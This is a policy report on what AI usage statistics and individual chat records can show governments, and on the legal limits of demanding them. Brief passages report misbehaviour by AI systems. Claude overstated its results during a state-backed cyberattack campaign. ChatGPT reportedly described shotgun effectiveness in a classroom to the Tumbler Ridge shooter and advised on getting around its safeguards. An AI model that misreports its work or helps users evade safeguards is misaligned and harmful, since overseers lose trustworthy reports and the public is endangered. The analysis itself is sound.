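A company's survey of its own customers cannot replace a national survey. About 30% of Anthropic's respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. The company also excluded infrequent users. Over a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within a year, but this finding applies to regular Claude users, and the general public may well think otherwise.

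A task's share of AI use can also be a poor guide to its importance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) covers 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, but the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A funding agency that followed the usage figures would fund the part of research where AI is easiest to use.

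### An independent check

Companies run nearly all of these studies on their own data. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo, in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel and Shayne Longpre led the AI Observatory, a project meant to provide such a source. It combines seven existing collections of conversations that users had agreed to share. The combined set contains 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. It has 85,633 turns, or about three and a half per conversation, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply.

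The researchers labelled the conversations with 145 features, including topic, style of exchange and whether the content was sensitive. They also applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to their collection. According to MINT Research, the method would have removed 48% of the conversations, which is not necessarily 48% of the 85,633 turns.

The removed conversations were disproportionately personal or sensitive. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of them, compared with 31.2% in Anthropic's analysis. Harassment and hate came up in 27.5%, compared with 5.66%, and sexual content in 16.7%, compared with 2.4%.

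The filter is reasonable for a study of the economy, because an official who wants to know how AI is changing accountancy does not need conversations about divorce. But the results do not cover everything people do with Claude, and a health ministry that assumed they did would miss much of what it most needs to know. Anthropic also publishes some figures on other uses. Its January index classified 46% of consumer conversations as work-related and reported personal and educational use separately, and the June report describes weekend requests for emotional support and medical information.

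The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the Observatory's data have their own biases. People may hold back sensitive conversations, so the true share that the filter would remove could be higher than 48%. But two of the seven collections come from Chatbot Arena and a related project, where many visitors come to test and compare models. Some type provocative requests to see what happens, which could raise the share of hateful or sexual content. We can't tell which effect is larger. The Observatory's dataset is also tiny compared with company samples, and it ends in 2025, so it misses most of the recent growth in work by AI agents.

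The comparisons between models need even more caution. The Observatory found more coding with Anthropic's models, more role-play with Gemini, more homework help with ChatGPT, and more news and politics with Grok. Misinformation was also concentrated in the Grok conversations. One of the seven collections consists of Grok conversations that users had shared. People may be more likely to share a political argument than a request for a packing list, so politics may appear more common with Grok partly because of how the researchers obtained the data.

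Comparing conversations over time within a single collection avoids some of these problems. In WildChat, conversations became longer between 2023 and 2025 and contained more small talk, and the models reminded users less often that they were chatbots. The researchers interpret this as a sign that more people were using AI for companionship, but WildChat may instead have attracted different users in later years. Even so, a regulator concerned about lonely teenagers would have good reason to look further, and a filter that kept only work-related conversations might have hidden the trend completely.

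The Observatory is useful to governments mainly because other people can reuse it. Its labels are public, so a researcher can change the selection rule and see how the results change, although the release does not include the conversations. A supervisor could also ask a company to apply the same labels to its own, much larger records and to explain any sharp difference from the Observatory's figures.

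### Dependence, misuse and harm

Usage statistics are useful for tracking how fast AI is spreading, roughly which regions and activities it has reached, and how those patterns change. They can also provide the first evidence of dependence. For example, if half of a country's water companies relied on one model, a regulator would want to know before that model had an outage.

Frequency of use does not measure dependence, though. A water company might use AI every day for letters that its staff could easily write, and only once a week for a calculation that none of them can do. In its survey, Anthropic asked users about the related worry that people lose skills when they delegate their work. Of the respondents, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and 57% said it had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic acknowledges that these are self-assessments and do not rule out a loss of skill.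 A better test would be how well an organisation works when the model is unavailable.

Governments would mostly be unable to detect rare misuse from usage statistics. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is a request for help with a serious cyberattack (an invented rate). A collection the size of the Observatory would have about a 78% chance of containing no such requests. A sample of a million conversations would contain about ten, and one as large as Google's about 150, but privacy rules and classification errors could still hide them. Misuse could also be recorded under a harmless category. A catalogue of lawful occupations has no entry for fraud, so a request for a convincing phishing email could be counted as business correspondence.

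Public collections of conversations don't fill the gap. According to *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that users had shared online, such datasets lag current use by 6 to 12 months and are often filtered to remove harmful material. Criminals are also unlikely to post their conversations publicly.

Harm is even harder to measure because it usually happens after the conversation ends. If conversations about chest pain doubled, chatbots' advice could be leading people to go to hospital sooner or to stay at home. A health ministry would need hospital records or a patient survey to find out which.

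## What would access to individual usage records add?

If a monthly table shows five requests for help with attacking hospital networks, a supervisor can't tell whether five people each asked once out of curiosity or one person asked five times during a break-in. Individual account records would usually make this clear, because they show what each user asked for, in what order, and over how many weeks. If a user pastes in an error message and asks for a corrected program, the records also show that the first attempt failed. Payment details and login addresses may link the account to others.

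### What companies have found in their own logs

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on some Claude accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the accounts to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was attacking about 30 organisations. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. It made thousands of requests, often several per second, far faster than a person could type. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) lists government agencies, large technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers among the targets. The attackers breached a small number of them.

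The logs alone did not reliably show which attacks had worked. Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that turned out to be useless. An official who read only the conversations could have counted too many victims, so investigators also need evidence from the targeted organisations.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. During that time it banned accounts, notified victims and chose to share information with authorities, so some officials knew about the campaign well before the public did. The public learned of it from a blog post that Anthropic released on November 13, as Fortune (2025) reported.

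Records can also reveal who is behind a propaganda campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. These accounts sometimes generated batches of short comments, which accounts on X and Telegram, apparently in different parts of the world, then posted. Readers would have seen unrelated people agreeing with each other, but the ChatGPT records showed that the comments had a common source. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes operators, probably in China, who criticised US technology policy. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports, so their accounts contained information about the job as well as the propaganda.

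OpenAI announced two larger operations on October 8, 2026, which The Record covered in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. A government that could compare the two Russian cases might start looking for similar research institutes.

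Some of the Russian claims spread far enough that officials denied them. Those officials knew the claims were circulating, but any government that OpenAI had not told privately had to wait until October 8 to learn what the ChatGPT accounts showed about where the claims came from. Earlier access could have helped the officials respond. It would not have shown how many people believed the claims, because ChatGPT's records end before the claims were published.

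Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is even harder to recognise from one conversation. In February 2026, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A busy programmer could easily reach the average of about 670 exchanges per account, but similarities between the accounts provided evidence of distillation.

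On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies may have had their own intelligence, but at least one developer had publicly made similar accusations more than six months earlier. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), a US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with US models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Usage logs can show how much a company copied, but not how much the copying improved its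 model.

Even complete records from one company may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that attackers increasingly appeared to use several companies' models. One group of likely Russian origin used ChatGPT to write instructions apparently meant for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the instructions but not the finished videos. A government with access to both companies' records could match the instructions to the videos, but it would also hold a great deal of information about other people.

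### How records reach a government now

Police usually have to ask for records. In the United States, they generally use a subpoena for account details and a search warrant for conversations. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives worldwide totals for the second half of 2025.

| Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, without conversations | 224 | 146 | 307 |
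| Conversations | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are very small for a service that had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In an emergency, such as a threat to someone's life, a US provider may disclose data without waiting for a court. OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. The other nine may not have described a real emergency, or OpenAI may have had no matching records.

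A warrant is of little use against someone the police have never heard of, so the company has to come forward first. US law requires providers that learn of child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. The law does not require providers to search for the material, though many do.

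OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the same months of 2024. The number of offenders may be lower because, as OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* explains, the company may submit several reports about the same user or image, and later supplements also count. The total also rises when a service gains users or gets better at finding child sexual abuse material, so abuse may not have grown eightyfold. A report may include the image and information about both the user and the child, which makes it far more intrusive than a statistic.

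A reporting duty suits child sexual abuse images unusually well because the image itself is usually illegal, whatever the user's intent, and software can match it against known images. A violent message is much harder to judge, because the same words could come from someone planning a murder, a crime novelist or an angry teenager.

China's reporting duty is much broader. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must warn the user or restrict, suspend or end the service. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities. During an inspection, providers must explain their training data and algorithms and give officials technical and data support. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months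 and to assist the police and state security agencies.

The Chinese measures also protect privacy to some extent by barring providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that identify users. But they ban content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms the country's image. A duty to report illegal activity can therefore cover political dissent as well as fraud, and its effects in a country that copied it would depend heavily on what that country's laws forbid.

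### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had played out violent scenarios with the chatbot. Human reviewers examined the account to decide whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Canadian law at the time did not require it to report threats of violence. In February 2026, the user killed eight people, including five students at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself.

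The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI had contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. She also disclosed that the user had opened a second account despite the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

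British Columbia gives a different account of the decision. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's leaders overruled them. No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the reviewers recognised the danger and management failed to act, whereas if OpenAI's version is right, its staff applied a standard that was too strict. In both versions, the automated system flagged the shooter's account about eight months before the attack.

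OpenAI had already begun to relax that standard before the letter. O'Leary wrote that the company no longer expects a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers an account, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June account. She did not estimate how many harmless users OpenAI would also refer to the police, and a government would need that number to judge whether the new criteria are an improvement.

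Canadian authorities have had mixed success in getting the records. OpenAI gave the second account to the police on discovering it, but refused the provincial government's request for the shooter's chat history. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce certain documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

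The conversations may also be evidence about OpenAI's product. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised the user on getting around its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says* (2026). A company in this position has a legal interest in what becomes public, which is a good reason not to leave disclosure entirely to it.

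### What Canada has proposed since

The federal government first put pressure on OpenAI directly. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in February, Solomon said Canadians expected AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way". *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he then asked the company to reconsider, for every message it had flagged in the past year, whether to refer it to the RCMP. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, describes reported talks about having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. This would take the decision away from the company, but more people would read private conversations.

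In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*. If a user states an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The bill's rules for chatbots do not require the company to tell the police.

Each company would have to give a new Digital Safety Commission a "digital safety plan". The plan must set out the company's criteria, "if any", for notifying the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. It must also state how many notices the company gave, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public version would omit those circumstances, and no version may contain personal information. Accredited researchers could get access to some of the data behind a plan, but the inventory they choose from excludes conversations.

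The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* reads this as a duty to publish policies and statistics instead of reporting incidents. On that reading, a company could have handled the June account exactly as OpenAI did and still complied with the disclosure rules. The commission would have known OpenAI's criteria and the number of referrals, and could have objected that the criteria were too narrow, but it would not have known about the account.

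The commission could go further and issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of law firms. Companies might follow even non-binding guidance closely, since the bill's penalties can reach several percent of worldwide revenue. An Epoch Times article on the bill argues that unclear duties and heavy penalties would together push companies to be too cautious and make them intermediaries between users and the police. A company that fears a fine for not reporting a user, but faces none for a mistaken report, will probably report too much.

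British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government for a stronger measure, a Criminal Code change to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and C-34 together would be adequate.

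C-34 is not yet law. On December 5, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and will consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide whether to add a reporting duty.

### One dangerous user in a million

Such a duty would require companies to pick out a few dangerous people from an enormous number of harmless ones. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose that one in a million is planning serious violence (an invented rate, like the others in this example). That makes 1,200 people. A very good detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

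- dangerous users found: 1,200 × 0.99 ≈ 1,190
- harmless users flagged: 1,199,998,800 × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

Only about one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous, because the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users, who outnumber dangerous users by a million to one. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless user in a million.

Having people review the flagged accounts could reduce false alarms. If reviewers confirmed 95% of the dangerous users the detector found and mistakenly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, false alarms would fall to about 12,000. But at ten minutes each, reviewing 1.2 million accounts would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year, and they would spend nearly all of that time reading innocent people's conversations.

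Another remedy is to run the detector on fewer people. Suppose a company checks only 1.2 million accounts with an earlier warning sign, such as a previous ban for violent content, and these include 80% of the dangerous users.

| Method | Dangerous users found | Harmless users flagged | Share of flags that are right | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all users | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% | 12 |
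| All users, then human review | 1,129 | 12,000 | 9% | 71 |
| Detector on the narrower group | 950 | 1,199 | 44% | 250 |
| Narrower group, then human review | 903 | 12 | 99% | 297 |

With both remedies, nearly every referral is correct, and reviewers have only about 2,150 accounts to read. But about 300 dangerous people go undetected, most of them because they never showed the warning sign. The choice of sign therefore matters. A previous ban is based on what someone did, whereas selecting people by religion or nationality would be discriminatory and would probably miss most of the danger.

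The last row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the detector's. Both may mistake a realistic murder scene in a novel for a real threat. OpenAI's reviewers look at flagged activity in context, because software may miss a user's intent, and users can appeal against bans. An appeal can restore a novelist's account, but it can't undo a visit from armed police.

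Repeated checks would also wrongly flag more people. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell on random users each time, it would wrongly flag about 5% of harmless users over a year, or some 60 million people. The actual number would be lower because the detector would often flag the same people again. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company states the period it covers.

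Finally, a person planning violence may never carry it out, and police may be able to do little if no crime has occurred. Banks face a similar problem when they report suspicious payments. Governments should therefore ask companies how many referrals led police to a real threat, because neither the detector's score nor the number of referrals measures this.

OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that human reviewers might refer users to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Many people were furious, Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. Some people who need help may now avoid discussing such threats or move to a model on their own computer, where no company can notice them.

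### Checking who the customer is

A referral is useful only if the police can find the person, and an account may contain little more than an email address. Identity checks, which banks call "Know Your Customer", would help with this and could also make it harder for a banned user to open a new account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

A rule proposed by the US Commerce Department in January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks.

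Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, proposes checks at several points in the AI supply chain. Providers would identify anyone who obtains enough computing power for a frontier model, or elevated access to a model's high-risk capabilities. They would also find out who ultimately controls that access, since a shell company might be buying it for someone else, and watch for signs that a customer was misusing the service or that someone had taken over the account. Microsoft also wants governments to agree on common minimum standards for verification, monitoring, record-keeping and information sharing, so that criminals can't go to the country with the weakest rules.

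The strength of this proposal is its limited scope. If 100,000 customers had elevated access, a detector with a 0.1% error rate would wrongly flag about 100 of them, few enough to review carefully. Most people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework would not have to show identification. But the checks would probably not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who used ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

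Extending the checks to everyone would intrude much more on privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners partly because they don't have to give their names. A database linking those conversations to passports would be very attractive to thieves and to governments looking for critics. People without suitable documents would also lose access. Canada's bill has led to a similar dispute over social media. As howardalaw points out, a ban on accounts for children under 16 would require platforms to check adults' ages too. Most adults would pass based on their account history, but users who seemed close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan.

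Criminals can also get around the checks by using someone else's identity. For example, the attackers who stole a company's key to its AI account would have appeared to be a verified customer. Microsoft's plan addresses this with continued monitoring of customers after the first check, so even a narrow identity scheme depends on someone examining usage records.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It already verifies many business customers and can spread compliance costs over a huge cloud business, while a small competitor might struggle to pay for the same staff and software. Governments could reduce this advantage by setting the thresholds high enough to exempt small purchases of computing power, but they would then have to watch for customers who split a large order among several providers. The providers could detect this only by sharing customer information.

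## What may a government lawfully demand, and how could it misuse it?

In the United States, a company can object that a demand for a capability report forces it to speak. A demand for users' conversations raises a different objection, that it invades their privacy. Even a lawful demand can do harm, because officials may use the information against critics or a company they have quarrelled with, or let it be stolen.

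### Capability reports and free speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a challenge to a reporting law can depend on which of three tests the court applies. Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech such as advertising, requires a substantial interest and a law that directly advances it without demanding more than necessary. The easiest test for a law to pass, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures.

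In September 2024, the social media company X won an appeal against reporting duties in California's AB 587. The law required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and on how many posts they had flagged in each. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied strict scrutiny and found these provisions probably unconstitutional. According to the opinion, available on FindLaw as *X Corp. v. Bonta*, companies had to "recast" their practices "in language prescribed by the State" and so reveal opinions on contentious issues.

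The blocked provisions included counts, so a law requiring AI usage statistics could be challenged on similar grounds. A compulsory table of refused requests, sorted into "extremism" and "misinformation", would look much like the one X refused to supply. A count of requests for malware would be easier to defend because that category is less political.

The same court blocked a California law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children. Those reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, so a state can't assume that keeping reports confidential makes a reporting duty constitutional.

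In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws, SB 253 and SB 261, in a case that may matter more for AI. The judges distinguished factual reports on a company's own operations from forecasts and from reports on other people's conduct, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026).

| California law | What companies must report | Court's preliminary view |
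|---|---|---|
| AB 587 | How they define and handle disputed kinds of content | Probably unconstitutional |
| Children's design code | Risks to children and plans to reduce them | Probably unconstitutional |
| SB 253, first part | Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Probably constitutional |
| SB 253, second part | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Probably unconstitutional |
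| SB 261 | Financial risks from climate change | Probably unconstitutional |
| AB 2013 | A summary of the data used to train an AI model | Probably constitutional; appeal pending |

By this reasoning, a developer's test results resemble a company's report of its own emissions, since they are facts about its product that could help a customer choose. A summary of catastrophic risk assessments is easier to challenge. The court objected that SB 261 made companies predict uncertain events and give value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, and a developer that estimates the chance of its model contributing to a disaster is also making a prediction. But the state AI laws let developers choose their own methods and describe the risks in their own words, which makes the laws easier to defend.

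Usage statistics fall between the two. They describe what customers do, but a company can count requests on its own servers, whereas it would have to estimate its suppliers' emissions or ask the suppliers for figures. The court's doubts about accuracy would therefore apply less strongly to usage statistics.

California could defend SB 53 more easily if it could show that reporting changes what AI developers do. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) notes that the court credited studies in which compulsory reporting cut companies' own emissions by about 7 to 8%. The court also suggested government estimates as a less burdensome alternative to some of the climate reports, so if a judge asked why the state doesn't test AI models itself, California would need an answer.

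All these rulings are preliminary, and they don't bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. The Ninth Circuit is also considering an AI case. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over AB 2013, and a district judge refused in March 2026 to block the law. As quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he reasoned that the summaries help the public decide whether to use a model. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, and warned that xAI might still win. The appeal court heard arguments on November 18 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

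### Trade secrets

xAI also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains. That amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

The main precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 Supreme Court case about safety data that pesticide makers gave to the Environmental Protection Agency. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether disclosing them was a taking depended largely on the law in force when the company submitted the data. If that law guaranteed confidentiality, the government might owe compensation for disclosing the data. A company that applied for a licence knowing the agency could publish its data had little basis for a claim.

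A legislature can therefore reduce the risk by stating in advance which parts of a capability report officials may publish or share. Promising secrecy and changing the rules later is riskier. The precedent fits AI imperfectly, because pesticide makers submitted data in exchange for permission to sell, but most AI developers need no licence.

### Conversations and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches. Police usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause and limit what they may look for. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by their bank, or in the phone numbers they dial, because they have voluntarily given that information to a company. Police could use this third-party doctrine to argue that a ChatGPT user has given up any constitutional right to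 keep the conversation from them.

The U.S. Supreme Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which concerned a week of location records from a phone company. It went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police looking for a bank robber had demanded data from Google on every phone within 150 metres of the bank. The Court ruled that this was a search, even though the data covered only a couple of hours and users had switched on the location service themselves. Justice Kagan wrote that people don't lose their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She compared the location records to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them.

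A chatbot conversation is much more like an email than a dialled number, so *Chatrie* gives users a strong argument that their chats are protected. It doesn't settle the question, because the case didn't involve a chatbot. Lower courts could treat a phone app differently from, for example, an AI tool on an office computer that the employer also monitors. Before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* said that protection for chat histories might depend largely on the limits of the third-party doctrine.

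The Court also didn't decide whether the warrant in *Chatrie* was valid. That question matters for AI because police could use a similar "reverse search" to ask an AI company to identify everyone who had asked about breaking into a particular hospital's network. According to Stanford CIS (2026), an internet law centre, the law professor Paul Ohm argues that reverse searches are probably not authorised by statute and likely violate the Fourth Amendment. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says that *Chatrie* may also affect warrants to identify people who typed certain search terms.

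Justice Jackson's separate opinion shows how little such a warrant can restrict police. The first stage found 19 devices, and police initially asked for more data on all of them, together with the account details. They cut the list to nine because Google insisted, not because the warrant required it, and eventually received three names. Google's insistence protected the other users, but a company that wanted a favour from the government might have resisted less.

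The federal Stored Communications Act of 1986 also generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from giving the contents to the government, with exceptions for emergencies and some other cases. Since a 2010 appeals court ruling on email, police have generally used warrants to get the contents. Stanford CIS argues that the act requires a warrant for prompts and a model's responses.

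How the act applies to chatbots is still open to dispute. Part of its protection depends on whether the company may read the material for purposes other than storing or processing it. If a company trains models on its users' conversations, the government could argue that this part doesn't apply. Police are already using warrants, though. Best Lawyers reports that the first known federal warrant to OpenAI for a user's history, issued in a dark-web investigation, became public in autumn 2025.

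A supervisor would have more trouble getting users' conversations than the police would. Judges issue these warrants in criminal cases, and an office that checks whether a developer ran its safety tests is usually not investigating a crime. A state legislature can't override the federal act to give its own office access. Unless Congress changes the law, an American supervisor would probably have to rely on statistics that don't identify anyone, or on conversations that users have agreed to share.

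### Demands for business records in bulk

Companies also have Fourth Amendment rights in their own records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to record their guests' details and show them to police on demand. A hotelier who refused could be arrested on the spot. The Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before a neutral decision-maker. It did not object to the requirement to keep records. It also said that police could use an administrative subpoena, which needs no probable cause, if the hotel could challenge it before complying.

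New York City later asked for much more. A 2018 ordinance required home-sharing platforms to hand over the names and addresses of their hosts every month, along with details of each listing. The city wanted to find illegal short-term rentals, but it had no particular reason to suspect most hosts. In *Airbnb v. New York* (2019), a federal district judge temporarily blocked the ordinance because it probably violated the platforms' Fourth Amendment rights. The parties settled the next year, and the city adopted narrower reporting rules.

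These cases suggest that a supervisor could require an AI company to keep certain records and could demand a defined sample, provided the company could object to a judge before paying a fine. A standing order for every customer's activity would be legally vulnerable. Conversations would be harder to obtain than hotel registers because users have their own privacy rights in them.

One precedent that favors the government is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report large cash transactions. The government could cite it to defend a narrow duty to report, for example, new customers who buy enormous amounts of computing power. Such a report would include the customer's name and the amount bought, but no conversations.

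### Twenty million conversations

The largest known court-ordered disclosure of chatbot conversations came from a private lawsuit. The *New York Times* and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, then accepted the company's offer of 20 million, according to The AI Report's *Federal Judge Orders OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample excluded business and education accounts and customers who connect their software directly to the models.

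OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations. A magistrate judge rejected this, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026 (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). Stein found that the magistrate had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (quoted in MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). OpenAI says it has complied (*Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*).

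The order doesn't entitle a government to the same data. The publishers had a specific claim to prove, OpenAI removed identifying details, and the court limited what the recipients could do with the logs. Judge Stein also relied partly on users having submitted their messages voluntarily. The Supreme Court gave that kind of argument little weight in *Chatrie* six months later, although that case concerned police searches rather than evidence in a civil case.

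Removing names from chatbot conversations may not hide who wrote them. In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters soon identified one user from her searches. Chatbot conversations are usually longer and more personal than searches.

Courts have disagreed about individual users' records too. Federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a defendant's chats with a consumer AI tool were not privileged. Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* explains that a claim of confidentiality can fail if the provider's privacy policy permits training on the data or disclosing it to others. But a New York state judge quashed a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research prepared for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

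### European law

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission require a model developer to provide the documentation the act makes it keep, and any further information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of scientists. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Officials who doubt a developer's account of its safeguards can therefore test them by trying to get around them.

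These powers could plausibly extend to some usage data, such as a count of the times a safeguard failed. Data protection law would restrict a demand for all conversations, because it requires a specific purpose, the minimum data needed for that purpose, and a limit on how long the data is kept. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it once they no longer need it.

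The EU's Court of Justice has considered a bulk demand much like New York's. Latvia's tax authority wanted a classified-advertising website to supply details of its car adverts every month, including sellers' phone numbers. In 2022, the court held that such a demand can be lawful, but only if it is limited to data the authority needs for a specific purpose and covers a period no longer than strictly necessary.

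The EU Court of Justice's rulings on communications are stricter. In 2014, it struck down a directive that had made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for at least six months. In 2016, it ruled that governments may not order general and indiscriminate retention of these records, even to fight serious crime. In 2020, it allowed an exception for a serious, genuine threat to national security, if the order is temporary and a court or independent body can review it.

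Those cases concerned records of who contacted whom, when and from where. A chatbot log also contains what the person wrote, and in 2015 the court said that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life. Under EU law, no public benefit can justify that. A court would still have to decide whether a conversation with a machine counts as a communication, but a European government that wanted every chat would have a very weak legal case.

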